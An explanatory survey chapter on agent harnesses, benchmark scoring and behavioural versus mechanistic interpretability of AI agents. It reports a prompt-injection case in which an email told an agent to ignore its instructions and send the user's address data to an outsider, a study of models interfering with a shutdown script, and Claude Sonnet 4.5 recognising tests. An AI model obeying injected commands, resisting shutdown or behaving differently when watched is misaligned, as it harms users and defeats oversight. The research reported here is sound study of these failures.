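The components in these studies differ in their instructions or in which existing model fills a role. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate copy of a model for each role, and they released their code as PettingLLMs. In one task, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, worked together to find a path across a 10 by 10 grid. One copy wrote and ran code, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. Reinforcement learning updated each copy using only the experience from its own role.

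The copy with the tools learned to write standard search algorithms, while its partner learned to interpret and correct the results. Together they solved 96% of the grids. When the researchers swapped the two sets of weights, so that each copy received the other's instructions, the success rate fell to 6%. A single untrained copy solved 5%, and an untrained pair solved 10%.

Zhao and colleagues take this drop as confirmation that the agents learned distinct and complementary functions. The swap shows that neither copy can take over the other's role without retraining. But each copy was responding to instructions it had never received in training. It might lack the other skill entirely, or it might have the skill but produce output in a form its partner can't use. Swapping one copy at a time, or allowing a little retraining after the swap, would help distinguish these explanations.

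The same paper also shows that the two roles don't need separate weights. A single copy trained on both roles solved 96% of the grids, while separate copies solved 97% in the same comparison. The swap is a kind of lesion, and training a shared copy is a kind of training ablation. The two methods give different results here, as they did for the maze agent's memory.

Whether separate weights help depends on the task. They raised the score from 20.9% to 24.0% on a programming benchmark, where writing code and writing tests are quite different jobs. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, shared weights scored higher, at 39.6% against 35.2%. Zhao and colleagues think the two roles overlap enough on these problems that each benefits from the other's training data.

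The two specialists also depend on having learned together. When the researchers trained each copy alone and then combined them, the pair solved only 16% of the grids. Different weights carry out the two functions, but each copy learned its function by working with the other, so testing one copy alone would miss much of what it does.

### How much credit belongs to the scaffold

An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, or harness, and several groups have tried to measure how much each contributes. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models across five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Eleven of the models ran in all five harnesses, giving 55 average scores, one for each pairing of model and harness. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in these scores and the choice of harness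 for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% was interaction between the two, mixed with noise.

These percentages depend on which models are compared. The average scores of the 12 models ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, and a very weak model does badly in any harness. Among the five best models, the model's share of the variation fell to 65.6% and the harness's share rose to 16.5%. The harness therefore matters more in choosing between leading models than the first set of figures suggests.

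Changing the harness can also change which model scores higher. In ShellBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi and 7.6 points lower in Claude Code. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that the harness could reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness had the highest average in ShellBench, though only by 0.01 points.

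Some models are much more sensitive to the harness than others. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 stayed between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. A harness can also change how many tokens a model uses without changing its score much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and the harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in whether attempts succeeded. But one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

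Much larger differences also occur. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. The paper adds that public results can't show which parts of a scaffold cause such gaps, because different teams built the scaffolds, which differ in many ways. Koc and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since changing the harness changes the instructions, the tools and the control code together.

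Extra support can also raise a score because it uses more resources. A planner that makes three extra calls to the model gives the agent more computation as well as a plan. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of a component state which support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it runs, and the model received two very different scores on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

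The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

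| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run with the adapter also cost less than the best run without it, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

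Raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, so the interaction between effort and harness is −25.6. In the maze example, a negative interaction meant that two parts could replace each other. Here it may mean only that an agent at 96.7% has almost no room to improve.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game again at every step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI changed both settings together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

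OpenAI concludes that evaluations usually measure choices about settings, prompts and harness design as well as the model. It recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. When it announced Astra, OpenAI presented the higher score as the model's own, saying that its new model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%.

ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

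TNW argues that Astra's 99.9% came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. It adds that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Both positions are reasonable, because they start from different ideas of the complete agent. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. In that view, the Standard harness lesions the agent's memory, and a low score shows how much the agent relies on it. ARC Prize starts from the simple interface and treats the developer's features as additions. In either view, the 37-point gap must come from the harness and the different effort settings, since the weights were identical. The adapter can only preserve reasoning the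 model has produced, so a less capable model might gain much less from it.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for the combat rules and one to predict where the patrols would move. An experimenter could delete any of these programs and see what happens, but no designer chose them, and another run might produce different ones. ARC Prize attributes the results in this harness to the model and its tools together.

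## Explaining an agent's behaviour without taking the agent apart

A single good explanation of an agent's behaviour that doesn't take the agent apart would be a counterexample to the strong thesis about decomposition. Experiments on behaviour can provide such explanations. For example, you can find out whether a friend navigates by street names or landmarks by sending her down a street with no signs and seeing if she gets lost.

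The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists mechanistic interpretability as one of four main approaches to interpretability. Of the other three, behavioural methods study how a system responds to different situations, attributional methods trace an output back to parts of the input, and concept-based methods look for human concepts in the activations.

### Pushing an agent across a corridor

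Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind ran six experiments on trained agents without looking inside the networks (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, 2021). One tested whether an agent remembers a cue or relies on its surroundings to store it.

The agent walks down a wide corridor and turns left or right at the end. A tile at the start shows where the reward is, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent can see only one square around its body, so the tile soon disappears from view. One agent had a memory layer and another had none, yet both chose the correct end at least 97% of the time.

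The agent without a memory does this by walking on the left after grass and on the right after sand, so that its position stores the cue. It then turns towards the nearer wall. As with the wall-following maze agent, someone who looked only at the scores would probably think that memory hardly matters.

The experimenters considered two ways for the tile to affect the final turn. It could work only through the agent's position in the corridor, or also through something the agent carries inside it. Watching the agents can't separate these possibilities, because position almost always matches the tile. The experimenters therefore pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor and let it continue. In the notation of causal analysis, they estimated probabilities such as

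$$P(\text{turn left} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{position} = \text{right}),\ \text{tile} = \text{grass})$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the position instead of waiting for it to occur.

| Situation | Correct turns with memory | Correct turns without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 99.6% | 10.7% |
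| Sand, pushed to the left | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The agent with a memory crosses back to the correct side, so it must hold the cue somewhere other than its position. This finding is about function and doesn't show how the memory layer stores the cue. It avoids a common problem with lesions, since disabling the layer might have disrupted other things the agent does.

The experiment worked because someone suspected that the agent was using its position as external memory for the cue. An agent that stored the cue in some other feature of its surroundings could have passed the same test. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of work, and that they don't know how to automate it.

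### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

An agent's choices can also reveal in detail what it knows about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent different goals can reconstruct the rules of its environment from the choices it makes.

The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that don't change. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe the full state. The agent takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

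The agent must also be competent, meaning that on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose the analyst wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The analyst gives the agent the goal of turning left or right, then pushing the door ten times. The agent succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than $k$ times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its first turn is a bet on whether the door will open more than $k$ times.

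If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a perfect agent turns right when $k$ is 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it turns left when $k$ is 7. A perfect agent switches between 6 and 7 only if the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide. The analyst needs only the agent's first move for each value of $k$ and can repeat the procedure for every state, action and possible next state.

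A less competent agent may choose the worse bet when the two chances are close, which makes the estimate less precise. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 at $n = 101$ and about 0.007 at $n = 10{,}001$. Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its world if it meets this standard on long enough goals. However, the agent can be badly wrong about rare events, because when $P$ is very small, the bound on the error is large relative to $P$.

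The guarantee does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for every goal about its next step, but whose choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a simplified procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The procedure still recovered the world's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

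The goals in the original proof are cumbersome, since "exactly five openings in ten pushes" covers 252 different sequences. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that goals with two sequences are enough. For example, the agent could choose between betting on a run of openings and betting on a single failure. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance is 34% for three openings in a row, 30% for one failure and 24% for four openings in a row. A perfect agent would therefore choose a run of three over the failure, but the failure over a run of four. Those two choices imply that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

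Cifuentes also extended the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state.

### What the choices leave hidden

Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent plans with it. An agent that works out each bet would make the same choices as one that looks up the answer in a table, so the procedure would recover the same model from both. By contrast, reading the Sokoban agent's plans from its activations did reveal something about how it reaches its choices.

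The procedure recovers the true rules of the world, which may differ from what the agent believes. If the agent is instead nearly optimal by its own beliefs, Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers those beliefs, correct or not. An analyst who sees only the agent's choices would need some other reason to decide which assumption holds.

Cifuentes points out that the required knowledge can be narrow. The agent has to know the door's odds but not how to get there, because the goals have no deadline and, after placing its bet, it can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Cifuentes suspects that penalising delay could make the theorem false.

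The theorem also leaves out many familiar agents. MuZero, for example, has only one goal in each game, and its learned model was accurate mainly for moves it often made. Having to handle many goals forces an agent to have more complete information.

Still, this is probably the best theoretical evidence that some understanding doesn't require decomposition. As Richens and colleagues note, the procedure works even when a company keeps an agent's weights private. It also doesn't have to be refitted when the network changes, whereas a probe may need to be.

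### Tracing an action through an agent's history

Language model agents have a written record of their instructions, tool results and earlier steps. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to find what led an agent to a particular action, including actions that cause no error and so don't look like failures.

Their method first replays the history one entry at a time. After each entry $C_i$, it calculates how likely the model would be to take the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The entry's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

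$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

If an entry raises the probability from 0.1% to 50%, its score is about 6.2. But when two entries contain the same information, the first may get all the credit. Unlike the Shapley value, this method scores entries only in the order they occurred.

For each sentence in the highest-scoring entries, the second stage adds two numbers. "Drop" is how far the log probability falls when the sentence is deleted from the history up to that entry. "Hold" is the log probability given the sentence alone minus the log probability given that whole history.

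In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project. The email contained a command to ignore earlier instructions and send the user's Amazon address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed. The method gave the email the highest score and, within the email, scored the malicious command highest. In another case, a financial assistant instructed to favour extreme frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

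Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight histories they had designed, all from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Five people independently marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those all five had marked. The method's top sentence was one of these in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for deleting one sentence at a time. Those percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may come from two cases.

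The test measures agreement with people's judgement, which is different from finding the real cause. A model could rely on a sentence that nobody would suspect, and a method that found it would score lower. Most of the test cases also had causes that are fairly obvious to a reader.

Adding drop and hold creates another problem. The log probability given the full history appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels:

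$$\text{drop} + \text{hold} = \log p(a \mid \text{sentence alone}) - \log p(a \mid \text{history without it})$$

Suppose two histories each consist of two sentences that together make an action 50% likely. In the first history, either sentence alone also makes the action 50% likely, while in the second, each alone makes it only 1% likely. Every sentence in both histories gets a combined score of zero, so this score can't distinguish redundant sentences from ones that work together. The Shapley value had the same weakness with the two maze agents. Reporting the drop and hold scores separately would reveal the difference.

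The method leaves the model whole but still applies decomposition and ablation to the history, dividing it into entries and sentences and removing them. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

### Web agents that use page elements that don't exist

Knowing which text influenced an action may not be enough to explain a mistake. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied agents that try to use parts of a web page that aren't there. One agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the CarMax website. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't in the list of available actions, when it could have clicked "Shop".

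The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on live websites. At each step it received a list of possible actions, and an action counted as hallucinated if it wasn't on the list. Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated.

The researchers first looked for the parts responsible for the hallucinations. They multiplied the output of each MLP layer by ten and added noise to each attention head, one at a time. Some of these changes caused hallucinations, but the results were often gibberish, whereas the agent normally invents sensible names for missing elements. The best combined intervention strengthened all the heads in layer 22 and weakened three MLPs. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones.

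The inputs were hard to isolate too. Restoring the model's normal activations after corrupting the list of actions recovered up to 36 percentage points of the probability of "Search", compared with less than two after corrupting the task description. So the list matters, but this doesn't show what about it makes the agent choose "Search". In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover its name from the history, so corrupting the list alone understated the list's role.

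In the Mary and John task, researchers can change a name and leave everything else the same. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create similar pairs of runs by deleting the valid action an agent had chosen. The agent hallucinated in only 38% of these cases, and after one step the two runs were on pages too different to compare.

Linear probes did better. Before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 could rank a hallucinated action above a valid one about 80% of the time. Shifting the activations along another probe's direction corrected up to 85% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. At those rates, 1,000 actions would include about 96 hallucinations instead of 326, compared with about 313 under the best intervention on heads and MLPs.

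But when the researchers changed the list from a data format called JSON to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and the steering much less effective, so the direction must partly reflect the format. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help, because the latents that best separated the two kinds of action mostly promoted unrelated words.

The researchers think these failures can build up over many steps. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier account of the project by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, calls them trajectory-level failures and contrasts them with surface-level ones, such as a malformed command. In hallucinating runs, the model had often settled on a general intention such as "Search" or "Find" by the later layers, before writing the element's name.

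This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The probe shows that, within a single step, a decision exists before the model starts to write. Earlier steps are part of the prompt and could have contributed to that decision, but the experiments don't identify when the agent committed to a plan.

A much simpler way to prevent these mistakes is to have the scaffold reject any action that isn't on the list of valid actions it already has. This would catch every hallucination by the study's definition, but it wouldn't explain any of them or guarantee that the agent's next choice was sensible.

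### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that we should expect results like these. They think complex systems usually can't be reduced to a few simple mechanisms. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, and any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out nearly everything. They also point to a long record of methods that attracted attention and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had recently deprioritized.

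In "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as scientists do when they study weather without tracking every molecule. Their preferred example is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then monitor or change those patterns.

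The argument about size is strong against complete accounts of a large model but weaker against partial explanations. A description of how a model chooses "her" after "The princess lost" can be useful even if it omits almost everything else the model does. Very large systems can also have short descriptions if they are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, so we need evidence about a model's structure, not just its size, to judge whether it can be described briefly.

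Representation engineering still requires access to the network's activations, although it doesn't divide the network into neurons or circuits. The steering in the web-agent study is a similar technique. It controlled the behaviour far better than interventions on particular parts did, but it explained little and depended on the format of the prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues may be right that reverse engineering requires dividing the network into parts, but Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that reverse engineering should be the goal.

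A common objection to purely behavioural methods is that an agent's behaviour in tests may not reveal what it would do elsewhere. In another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to collect a reward in the southern part of a room. It succeeded 98.6% of the time there, but only 23% when the experimenters moved the reward to the north. Anyone who tested the agent only in the south would have thought it could find the reward anywhere.

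More tests can catch this mistake if somebody thinks of them. Otherwise, a prediction must depend on assumptions about the agent. Déletang and colleagues watched an agent collect a red reward in one room and predicted, with a probability of 0.992, that it would have done the same in another. This confidence depended on their assumption that every agent prefers either red or green, and on having trained one of each kind for comparison.

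Aghzal and colleagues add that behavioural tests can miss rare failures and can't show what in the network causes them. They hope to prevent failures by monitoring the mechanisms by which a model commits to a plan. But their own probes became unreliable when the list's format changed, so an internal monitor can also fail outside the conditions it was trained on and has to be tested in new ones.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

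In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". They argued that researchers should start from a problem that matters for the safe development of AI, called a North Star, and measure progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem with a checkable result.

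The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest technique that might work. A researcher would read the model's written reasoning, change its prompt or train a linear probe before attempting anything more complicated. The team still sees a place for exploratory work and for studying a model's internals, but it rejects the assumption that a deeper explanation is automatically more useful.

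One of the team's investigations, from earlier in 2025, required little examination of the model's internals. In a test by another group, language models sometimes interfered with a script that was going to shut down their computer before they had finished a set of problems. This looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind researchers read Gemini's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems took priority. When they clarified in the instructions that allowing the shutdown came first, the interference stopped.

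Changing the instructions and observing the result resembles the experiment in which Déletang and colleagues pushed an agent across the corridor. It explains why the model resisted shutdown in the shutdown test, though a model might resist elsewhere for a different reason.

Tests are harder to trust when a model can recognise them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. When researchers suppressed directions in its activations associated with detecting tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Nanda and colleagues present this as an example of pragmatic interpretability. The method needed access to the model's activations, but no account of the circuits that detected tests.
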